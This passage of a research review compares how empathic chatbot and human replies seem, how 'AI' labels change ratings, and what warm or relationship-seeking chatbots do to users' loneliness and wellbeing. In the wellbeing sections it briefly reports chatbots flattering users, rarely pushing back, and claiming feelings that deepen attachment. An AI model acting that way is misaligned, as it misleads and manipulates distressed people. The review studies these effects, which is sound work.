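| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Responds to the details of what the patient wrote | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
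| Uses collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Has a clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Validates the feeling or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

ChatGPT's answers stood out from the physicians' more for seeming unhurried and picking up on what the patient had said than for explicit sympathy. When the researchers grouped related features, the group that included validation, reassurance and attentive listening predicted higher empathy ratings for both kinds of answer. The features explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for the physicians' answers but only 22% for ChatGPT's, so it is less clear why some of ChatGPT's answers seemed more empathetic than others.

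A 52-word answer will often seem hurried, so length and apparent effort are hard to separate. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies received higher compassion ratings, and suggests that readers also like replies that propose specific actions. *EmPO* (2024) found that length affected human judgements even when most of the chatbot replies were no longer than two sentences, though only on some aspects of empathy.

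But length does not fully explain the models' higher ratings. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, writers with a background in psychology produced replies averaging 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote less, at 147 and 166 words. Independent raters still gave the models 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy and the human writers 3.71. The effect sizes were 0.37 to 0.45, well below those in the medical studies, perhaps because these writers had room to express sympathy and knew that this was their task.

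Chatbots can lose some of their advantage when their answers are short. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' answers, but its short answers did not. The study was too small to show that the short answers and the clinicians' answers were equally empathetic.

Consistency may also help chatbots' ratings. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, 188 people rated replies to 19 complaints. ChatGPT's median scores mostly stayed between 8 and 9 out of 10, while those of the hospital staff ranged from 3 to 6. But ChatGPT's replies were also three times as long, and in the ratings of r/AskDocs answers that Ruben and colleagues collected, its scores varied about as much as the physicians'.

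The psychologist Mark Thornton offers an explanation for this consistency in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026). He compares a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses, which is often more accurate than most individual guesses because their errors cancel out. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* gives his example of a livestock fair in 1906, where the average of hundreds of guesses came close to a cow's true weight. A model trained on millions of attempts at comfort may similarly avoid the clumsy remarks that spoil many of them.

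This appealing idea is an analogy, not a tested mechanism. A cow has one true weight, but two distressed people may need opposite replies. Later training also shapes a chatbot's style, so its replies are not simply an average of what people have written.

Chatbots also say little about themselves. This might raise their ratings by keeping attention on the person in distress, since a story that begins "The same thing happened to me" can shift attention to the person telling it. It might also lower their ratings, because hearing about a shared experience can be very comforting. Gueorguieva and colleagues don't isolate the effect, and Ruben and colleagues didn't code self-disclosure.

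### From a reader's rating to a person's comfort

A high rating shows that a calm reader recognises signs of care in a message, but it is weaker evidence that the message would comfort the person it was written for. That person may be too upset to read 200 words, may already have tried the suggested remedy, or may notice that the reply has misunderstood a crucial detail. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), an article broadly favourable to such systems, treats whether recipients feel understood and cared for as a central question.

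Lay readers, who supply many of the ratings in this research, are not especially good judges of the text either, as Kumar and colleagues found with their crowd workers. Lay readers' preferences still matter because most chatbot users are not experts in communication, but people can prefer a reply without accurately judging how well it shows understanding.

Rating a single message also favours chatbots that paraphrase, validate and advise all at once. A short question such as "What worries you most?" may be the best thing to say, but its value depends on the answer and on what the helper does with it. Ruben and colleagues excluded answers that asked for more information, because these implied that the conversation had continued. Quartz (2026) makes a similar objection about therapy, where trust develops over many sessions and a reply that impresses once might not sustain a patient for months.

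The advantage could also fade as people get used to the phrasing. Ruben and colleagues suggest that readers may have rated ChatGPT highly partly because they rarely hear such phrases from their doctors. If so, readers would be less impressed once every clinic used the same phrases in its messages, and regular chatbot users may already have noticed that the replies follow a formula.

Patients judging messages about their own care, however, can find a clinician's more empathetic than a chatbot's. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (2025), people treated at an emergency eye clinic read an explanation by a clinician and one by GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They rated the clinician's text as more empathetic by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but those who preferred one text overall were split roughly evenly. The difference in empathy ratings is modest,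 and the texts were discharge instructions rather than messages of consolation.

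## Does it matter to people that the comfort comes from a machine?

Chatbot users know that a machine is answering them, but many of the ratings in the previous section came from readers who didn't know who had written each reply. Those ratings therefore mostly measure the text. To find out how knowing the author changes people's reactions, researchers separately vary who wrote a reply and who readers are told wrote it. The change caused by the stated author is called the label effect.

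### Separating the author from the label

Ruben and colleagues used the full version of this design in their experiment with answers from r/AskDocs. They told each participant, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written the answer. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Readers believe a physician wrote it | Readers believe a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
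| A physician really wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| ChatGPT really wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |

The differences within each column show the effect of the text, and the differences within each row show the effect of the label:

effect of the real author = [(3.65 − 2.58) + (3.30 − 2.33)] ÷ 2 = 1.02

label effect = [(2.58 − 2.33) + (3.65 − 3.30)] ÷ 2 = 0.30

If every label had been true, the researchers could have compared only 3.30 with 2.58, a difference of 0.72 that combines the advantage of ChatGPT's text with the disadvantage of its label.

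The exact effect sizes are uncertain. The effect of the author is larger here than the 0.65 points in the paper's overall comparison. The researchers also excluded about 1,000 of the 2,484 people they recruited, perhaps many of them for misremembering who had supposedly written the answer. That left 978 people who believed a physician had written it and only 476 who believed a chatbot had. If the groups started out equal in size, those who remained may not be fully comparable.

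### Replies to people's own troubles

Ruben's participants only imagined being the patient, whereas in *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a complex situation in their own lives. Each person then received a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat or from a human, labelled, sometimes falsely, as coming from AI or a human. The AI replies made people feel more heard and better understood, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were true. The AI label therefore cancelled out about all of the gain from the AI's better text, whereas in Ruben's experiment it cancelled out less than a third, possibly because the physicians' hurried answers were easier to improve on.

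In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI by having AI write every reply. They ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, some believing that an AI would answer and others that another participant would. After 60 seconds, everyone received a reply from GPT-4. The replies varied with the stories, but the model and its instructions were the same.

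People who believed a human had written to them rated the reply as more empathic than did those who believed an AI had (effect size 0.34). They also felt more mutual warmth and trust (0.43). These are small to medium effects. At 0.34, a randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time. Across the nine studies, replies attributed to humans also produced more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The result held for different reply lengths, delays and language models.

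People also rated a newer model's replies as less empathic when the replies were labelled as AI. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study as a class project, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 272 participants. The model's replies averaged 9.15 out of 10 for empathy when labelled as human and 8.46 when labelled as AI, an effect size of 0.47. (The text of the write-up gives slightly different averages from its statistical output.) Even participants who knew that a machine had answered them found the replies highly empathic.

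How much lower people rate a reply when it is labelled as AI-written depends on what the reply expresses. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which Rubin and colleagues told the model to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or care. The label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that emphasised understanding, but people rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. Zhao also found that the label had a clear effect on ratings of shared feeling and care but not on ratings of understanding. Readers can't check for care in the text as they can for understanding, so they may judge it by who they think wrote the reply.

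### Suspecting a machine's help

People don't always believe the label on a reply. In a study by Rubin and colleagues, some participants who were told their partner was human still suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped write the reply. The more they suspected this, the less empathic and supportive they found it. Zhao's smaller study found a relationship in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

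People also find advice less empathic when they are told that a human and an AI produced it together. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 1,050 people medical advice and attributed it to a human, an AI or a human working with AI. Compared with the "human" advice, people rated the "AI" advice less empathic by an effect size of 0.27 and the joint advice by 0.26, so naming a human collaborator made almost no difference.

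This matters for people who use chatbots to help them comfort others. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologist Daryl Cameron suggests that someone too tired to write another condolence message could use AI as a guide. The message might well improve, but the recipient may value it less if they suspect AI helped write it. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked on Rubin's studies, warns that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. Short experiments can't confirm this prediction, because the habits it describes would take years to form.

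### How robust is the label effect?

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, question how much it matters whether advice is labelled as human or AI. They used 100 pieces of relationship advice, half by people and half by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers had found them especially human-sounding. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on ratings of quality, understanding, shared feeling or concern. GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice on quality, understanding and concern, and about the same on shared feeling.

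The label may still have had a small effect. The average rating was lower with the AI label than with the human one in all eight comparisons (four qualities for each kind of author). The manipulation was also weak, since 31% of the original participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions and were excluded. A second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of shared feeling from 3.41 to 3.08. Ratings of understanding and concern did not fall enough to meet the researchers' strict statistical threshold.

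In Festor and colleagues' experiments, the text mattered more than the label saying who wrote it. But the participants were judging advice for someone else's relationship and did not need comfort themselves. People may care more about who is writing when the reply is meant for them.

### When the AI label helps

People also judge those who confide in them, and a machine may seem safer. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 adults imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about what had happened and then heard a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but half believed it came from a coworker and half from an AI system.

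| Feeling after the message, from 1 to 5 | "Coworker" | "AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 3.45 | 3.00 |
| Anxiety | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| Stress | 3.39 | 2.97 |
| Negative mood | 3.06 | 2.80 |

A second study with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline. The AI label again did better, so the coworker's familiarity can't explain the result. A third study used live exchanges about real unpleasant encounters, in which a human or GPT-3.5 sent one supportive message. People again feared judgement less with the AI (1.39 against 1.74), but they were no less anxious or stressed than those who had written to a human. Fear of judgement was already low in both groups, so the AI had little room to reduce it.

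Low expectations may help the AI too. In a pilot study, people rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.69 out of 7 and humans' at 6.41. Raveendhran and Foulk later had all participants talk to the same GPT-4o chatbot, but half believed they were writing to a hotline worker. Those who knew it was an AI were more likely to say its empathy exceeded their expectations. In another study with the same set-up, participants who knew it was an AI rated the support as more effective, giving it 3.00 out of 5, compared with 2.59 from those who believed they were writing to a hotline worker.

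The two projects asked different questions, which may explain why that last result seems to contradict Rubin's. A person can find a reply less empathic because a machine wrote it and still consider it a dependable way to calm down. The supposed hotline worker may also have disappointed people by writing like a chatbot. Raveendhran and Foulk studied minor slights, such as rudeness from a stranger, where embarrassment may matter more than the need to be cared for. Someone ashamed of what they have done may prefer a machine because no other person is there, which is the same reason a grieving person may find it inadequate.

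### What people choose when they can

Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether to get a reply from a human or an AI, a preference that experiments with assigned replies can't show. Every reply was truthfully labeled. In the first study, participants read 20 short descriptions of suffering and imagined themselves in each. In one, you visit your father to finally tell him how much you care, and find that he has died in his sleep. After each description, participants wrote three words for how they felt, then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The card showed a reply that one of five research assistants, or GPT-4o, had written earlier for that situation, and participants rated it.

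The second study repeated this with students. The third replaced the research assistants' replies with better ones written by selected laypeople and trained crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described six experiences of their own, three good and three bad, and chose who should answer each. They knew they would receive replies to two of the six. About eight hours later, the researchers invited them back to read the replies, which came from GPT-4o or from a stranger recruited online.

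| Study | Participants | Choices of a human | People who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined suffering | 152 adults | 57.1% | 25.0% | 0.89 for overall quality |
| 2. Imagined suffering | 196 students | 57.8% | 16.3% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3. Imagined events, better human writers | 195 students | 62.1% | 11.3% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |
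| 4. Own experiences | 148 adults | 58.4% | 25.7% | 0.26 for both |

In every study, people chose humans more often than chance would predict, yet rated the AI replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The AI replies' leads are in points on a seven-point agreement scale.

Both effects in the paradox are fairly small. Indifferent people would choose humans half the time, so 57% or 58% is a slight preference, and many people used both decks. The AI's lead was also much smaller in the third study, which compared it with better writers.

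The ratings have a further weakness, because people rated only the replies they had chosen. In the fourth study, most participants rated one human reply and one AI reply, but the two replies responded to different experiences. If participants chose a human reply for their most painful experiences, the human writers had the harder task. That could explain some of the AI's lead in that study, though the AI's text also did better in Yin's experiment, which used random assignment.

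### Why choose a reply that rates lower?

Participants chose before reading, so they relied on their expectations. Many people would pick the human deck if they shared the very low expectations of AI empathy found in Raveendhran and Foulk's pilot. But inexperience with AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cameron reports that frequent users were not noticeably more willing to choose AI.

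People may also want a person's attention, which better writing can't supply. Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate AI reply or a human one after a delay, and many chose to wait. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Some waited just so that a human would read their story, even though they would get no reply, so the quality of the writing can't explain their choice.

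The questionnaires may not measure the full value of that attention. Wenger and colleagues found that AI did not reliably beat good human writers on how connected people felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed. A general distrust of algorithms could also contribute, since people resist AI advice on other subjects, such as dating and moral dilemmas. The studies don't separate these explanations. None of them makes the choice irrational, just as it isn't irrational to prefer a clumsy note from a friend to an elegant one from a stranger.

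### Alone at night with nobody to ask

In the choice task, participants could always choose a human without any inconvenience. Someone awake with grief at three in the morning may have to choose between using a chatbot, waking a friend and waiting until morning. We can't infer what people want in that situation, or what would help them, from the 57% who would pick a human from two equal decks. Rubin's waiting experiment is closer to that situation, but a paid participant recalling an emotional event can probably wait more easily than someone in the middle of a panic.

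In the Penn State interview, the doctoral student Joshua Wenger similarly suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. To test this, researchers would have to compare replies from an openly labelled chatbot with no reply, among people who are upset at the time. An earlier experiment offers indirect support. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, it showed that people benefited from disclosing their emotions in a 25-minute conversation whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Describing a problem to a responsive listener may therefore help even when the listener is a machine.

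The human option in these studies was also a stranger. People might choose a close friend far more often than 58% of the time, or they might avoid a close friend because they would have to see that friend the next day.

### Who minds more, and who minds less

In both of Festor's experiments, people with a more favourable view of AI gave higher ratings on all four qualities, but taking this into account did not change the main results. Participants' self-reported empathic ability had no significant effect.

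Researchers have found little sign of an age difference among adults. Age didn't affect the ratings in Festor's experiments. Wenger's students, who averaged 19 years old, chose humans about as often as the adults in the first study, who averaged 37. The label effect was somewhat larger in Zhao's sample, whose median age was 46.5, than in Rubin's original one, which averaged 28.4, but two studies can't establish a trend, and these two also used different models. These results don't show how children would respond.

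There is even less evidence on loneliness and culture. Wenger and colleagues list loneliness among the traits future studies should examine, so it remains unclear whether lonely people accept a machine's comfort more readily or feel its limits more strongly. Rubin and colleagues recruited participants in several countries, but Ruben's participants and those of Raveendhran and Foulk all came from the United States. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that their results may not apply in cultures with different norms about judging others and seeking support.

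### Is the comfort empty or deceptive?

Perry argues against machine empathy on the grounds that a person who comforts you spends time and emotional energy they could have kept for themselves, which signals that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing, so the same words from it don't signal this. Other critics add that the words are deceptive because they imply a concern that doesn't exist.

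Another reason, which the psychologist Desmond Ong gives in the Association for Psychological Science article, is that empathy between people builds a relationship that both can turn to later. In the psychologist Molly Crockett's terms, such empathy is "thick", while a chatbot's sympathy is "thin" because it is one-sided.

Michael Inzlicht, Cameron and two colleagues instead judge a machine's sympathy by whether it helps the recipient (*In praise of empathic AI*). They accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort just for them. They also fear that tireless sympathy from machines could make ordinary human sympathy seem disappointing.

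The data partly support Perry's argument, since people do care who is behind the words and how much effort went into them. In Wenger's second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. But participants in all four studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than people had put into theirs. Some may have seen effort in the long, attentive text, while others may have answered as if a person had written it. The second group's ratings would not show that they believe a machine makes an effort.

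The stronger claim, that machine sympathy is worthless to the recipient, fits the data poorly. Both camps want users to know when they are talking to a machine, and *In praise of empathic AI* calls hiding it dishonest and manipulative. The fairest comparison is therefore between AI text labeled as AI and human text labeled as human. In that comparison, the AI text did as well as the human text in Yin's experiment and better in Ruben's and Wenger's. The human text came from strangers, however, and Perry's argument is most persuasive for people who know us and choose to make an effort for us.

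Ratings can't settle whether the comfort is deceptive. A forged letter from an estranged brother might comfort someone enormously and still wrong them. But a user who knows that a chatbot feels nothing and likes its replies anyway hasn't obviously been deceived, just as a reader isn't deceived by a novel. The researchers now largely agree on the facts. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review that Inzlicht and Perry wrote with Ong and Amit Goldenberg, concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic, mark it down when they think a machine wrote it, and still prefer human empathy. The remaining dispute is over how much weight to give a recipient's comfort against the missing care.

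### Compassion without a claimed feeling

A chatbot can disclose that it is a machine and still say things that aren't honest. When Inzlicht and his co-authors tried ChatGPT, it used words suggesting that it shared their feelings, while also stating that it can't share feelings as humans do. They wondered how much such disclaimers matter to people. It would be simpler for the chatbot not to suggest that it shares people's feelings.

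Consider two replies to the person whose father died before the visit:

- "My heart is breaking with you."
- "You had gone there to tell him how much you cared, and you never got the chance. That is a very painful way to lose him. Is anyone with you tonight?"

A chatbot that writes the first reply claims to feel an emotion. The second reply names what the person lost and addresses what they may need next, without saying anything about the writer. Most readers would probably call that reply compassionate.

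Several results favour replies that express understanding or concern over replies that claim to share the person's feelings. Rubin and colleagues found that the AI label barely affected how people received replies centred on understanding. In exploratory analyses, Wenger and colleagues found that AI's lead was larger when replies expressed concern than when they shared in the person's experience. Readers in Festor's study also saw no advantage for GPT-4 in shared feeling.

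The second style might still incur some of the penalty, because Rubin's participants also discounted expressions of care from a machine. No experiment has yet given people who know they are talking to a chatbot the same reply with and without the claimed feelings. Until one does, developers should be careful about training models on scoring schemes such as EPITOME, which would favour claims such as "My heart is breaking with you."

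## What do empathetic chatbots do to their users' wellbeing and behaviour?

A sympathetic chatbot can improve someone's mood for a while, but in a large trial, a warmer and more sociable model did not measurably improve its users' wellbeing over a month. A chatbot built for therapy has reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, although its sympathetic style may not be the reason. The clearest effect on behaviour is that flattery makes people less willing to apologise.

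Evidence on how empathetic chatbots affect users' wellbeing and behaviour comes from usage data and randomised trials. Usage data show how people normally use chatbots, but they can't show whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different chatbots by chance, so a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the chatbot. But if participants choose how long to chat, a link between time spent and loneliness is still just a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign chat time.

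### Mood during one conversation

For a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic used software to rate users' messages on a five-step scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). In conversations with at least six user messages, it compared the first three with the last three. People who came for coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice typically ended slightly more positive than they began. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of these conversations, which could have let users' views of their situation grow more negative, so Anthropic was reassured to find no clear downward spiral.

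Anthropic notes in a footnote that the score can rise without the user feeling better. For example, someone might start with "They fired me this morning", which is negative, and finish by asking how to claim unemployment benefits, which is neutral. The score would rise by 0.5, but the person may feel just as bad.

Anthropic also had no comparison group of people who called a friend, wrote in a diary or did nothing, and it didn't follow anyone after the conversation ended. People who left after two messages, perhaps because the replies annoyed them, are missing from the data. A rise in mood also doesn't show that the reply was good, because telling users that their manager "obviously had it in for" them might cheer them up as much as a candid answer would.

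### Who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied use over longer periods. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, or the chatbot using a pet name. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

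Emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly wrote or spoke in English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Signs of emotional use appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a small number of people. Averaging over all users could easily hide an effect on this group.

The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies. Power users were slightly more likely than the random sample to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distressed if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may be overrepresented.

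Most power users' emotional use of the chatbot stayed level or declined over the following weeks, while a minority's increased. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives caused these increases.

In their usage data, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, probably because people who already want an emotional conversation choose voice. When the researchers decided who would use voice, in the trial described next, they found no clear difference of this kind. Usage data can therefore be misleading about whether a human-sounding voice draws people into emotional conversations.

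### The four-week ChatGPT trial

The two organisations recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person one of three modes (text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one) and one of three types of conversation (personal topics such as a treasured memory, practical ones such as budgeting, or whatever the participant liked). By the end, each of the nine resulting groups had about 109 people.

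Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation significantly affected any of the four outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

Phang and colleagues' summary of the same trial was more favourable to voice. They reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent chatting. But the assigned chatbot could have affected how long people chatted, and adjusting for something the treatment may have changed can create a difference or hide one, so the finding of no significant effects is safer.

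Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217. Squaring it gives

(−0.217)² ≈ 0.047

so differences in time spent go with about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who socialised less at the start also tended to use the chatbot slightly more.

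| Finding | Where it comes from | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, tone and topic had no significant effect on the four outcomes | Random assignment | Yes, though the trial could have missed small effects |
| People who chatted longer ended up lonelier and more dependent | Participants' own choices | No |
| On average, participants became less lonely but also socialised less | Comparison of before and after, with no group that avoided chatbots | No |
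| A few heavy users account for much of the emotional use | Usage data | No, it only describes who does what |

Even the first finding calls for caution, because only 981 people, or 39% of those recruited, finished the trial, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently. The trial also didn't compare a sympathetic chatbot with a cold one. The engaging voice gave more emotional cues than the neutral voice, but the ordinary text version gave more than either, and participants didn't clearly show more emotion in response to the engaging voice.

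News coverage can make the correlation sound like an effect. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports growing evidence that chatbots won't cure loneliness, which is fair. But the article's photo caption says research indicates that chatbots increase loneliness, which the OpenAI and MIT trial doesn't establish.

### A model steered to seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's manner much more precisely. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, steered a Llama model by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. They used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's usual behaviour) to +1 (very sociable).

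A "relationship-seeking" model expressed sympathy, but it also joked, claimed emotions and personal experiences, disclosed more about itself over time and showed an interest in the user. The trial therefore tested warmth together with other behaviours, and a compassionate model that claimed no feelings might have different effects.

The main trial had 2,028 participants, chosen to match the UK's adult population, and 89% finished it. They talked to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK politics, and varied whether the model remembered earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

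The table compares people assigned to the two relationship-seeking levels with those assigned to the two relationship-avoiding ones. The first seven rows are in points on a 100-point scale, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Found the model engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it likeable | +5.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
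| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the model as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (not significant) |

The emotional health measure combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health measure combines loneliness and social connection. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a tiny average effect over a month, in either direction.

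Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder models did, but the improvement shrank over the month. This could explain how Anthropic found a rise in mood even though there was no lasting benefit.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

After the first conversation, participants rated the sociable models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. They had come to find the sociable models slightly less engaging and the cold ones more engaging.

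By contrast, participants' attachment grew. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, their sense of being understood declined.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to a distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They calculate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Put another way, the risk rises by

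1 ÷ 23 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the figure was one in 11, or about 9 percentage points. This figure is more relevant here because that combination resembles using a warm chatbot for support. But "wanting" in this analysis means being sad when a conversation ends, which is far short of clinical dependence, and the researchers followed each person for only four weeks.

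They also checked whether attachment showed in behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their model at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as among people in another study who had talked to a model only once, although the researchers hadn't randomised people between the two studies. Politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes. The more sociable half of the models didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the colder half, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest model. Of the people who said goodbye to that model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels of sociability.

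Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because the model's displays of emotion seemed excessive. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a strength of 0.28 and that models had been becoming more relationship-seeking each year. If so, ordinary chatbots were moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

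People assigned to discuss emotional topics relied on the model more than those assigned to discuss politics, by 8.6 points, and their emotional health was slightly worse after a month, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was somewhat better off. This comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that discussing emotional topics didn't harm people, and that they missed a benefit the politics group received.

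### What the chatbot is compared with

Studies disagree about whether chatbots reduce loneliness partly because they compare chatbots with different things. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week study in which students texted a chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or kept a journal. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to listen actively, validate emotions and express care. Students who texted a person became less lonely, and those who texted the chatbot did not, although both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. The chatbot's sympathetic style evidently didn't replace human contact, but the study can't show whether it helped at all because no group texted a less sympathetic chatbot.

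A longer study, reported in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, found that people who used the companion app Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. They were also less socially anxious. But users of a companion app may have a very different experience from people who occasionally confide in a work assistant.

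*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, found small benefits from an AI wellbeing tool. Loneliness declined in both groups over the semester, as students got to know each other, but it declined slightly faster among those who had the tool (a standardised effect of 0.03). The tool also slightly increased positive mood and the sense of belonging. The trial tested the tool as a whole, so it doesn't show whether empathy caused these gains.

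### Therabot and the case for benefit

The best evidence that a chatbot can help people in distress comes from Therabot, Dartmouth College's therapy chatbot. It was trained on expert-written dialogues that follow established psychotherapy practice, particularly cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Therabot holds open-ended conversations and is meant to be warm as well as useful.

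In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Within each of these groups, they randomly assigned people to use the chatbot, Therabot, or to join a waiting list.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures measure change within the Therabot group, so they overstate the chatbot's effect, because people often join a trial when they feel especially bad and then improve somewhat without treatment. The comparison with the waiting list accounts for this, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows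 Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot did better than waiting for all three kinds of symptom.

That result matters because many people have no other help. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), study co-leader Nicholas Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Dartmouth also reports that participants said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. However, no group in the trial saw a therapist, so the trial did not compare Therabot's results with a therapist's.

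Therabot's success doesn't show that an empathetic style makes people better, because its users also received therapeutic techniques, regular prompts to talk, a way to talk about their day, and a reason to expect improvement, which people on the waiting list didn't. Heinz and colleagues deliberately combined proven techniques with the "nonspecific factors" that help in most kinds of therapy, such as a trusting relationship. To isolate the effect of the style, researchers would need to compare Therabot with a version that taught the same exercises in a neutral tone.

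As part of the treatment, staff also monitored the conversations and could intervene, which nobody does when a person confides in ChatGPT. The researchers caution that chatbots of this kind, without clinicians' oversight, can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

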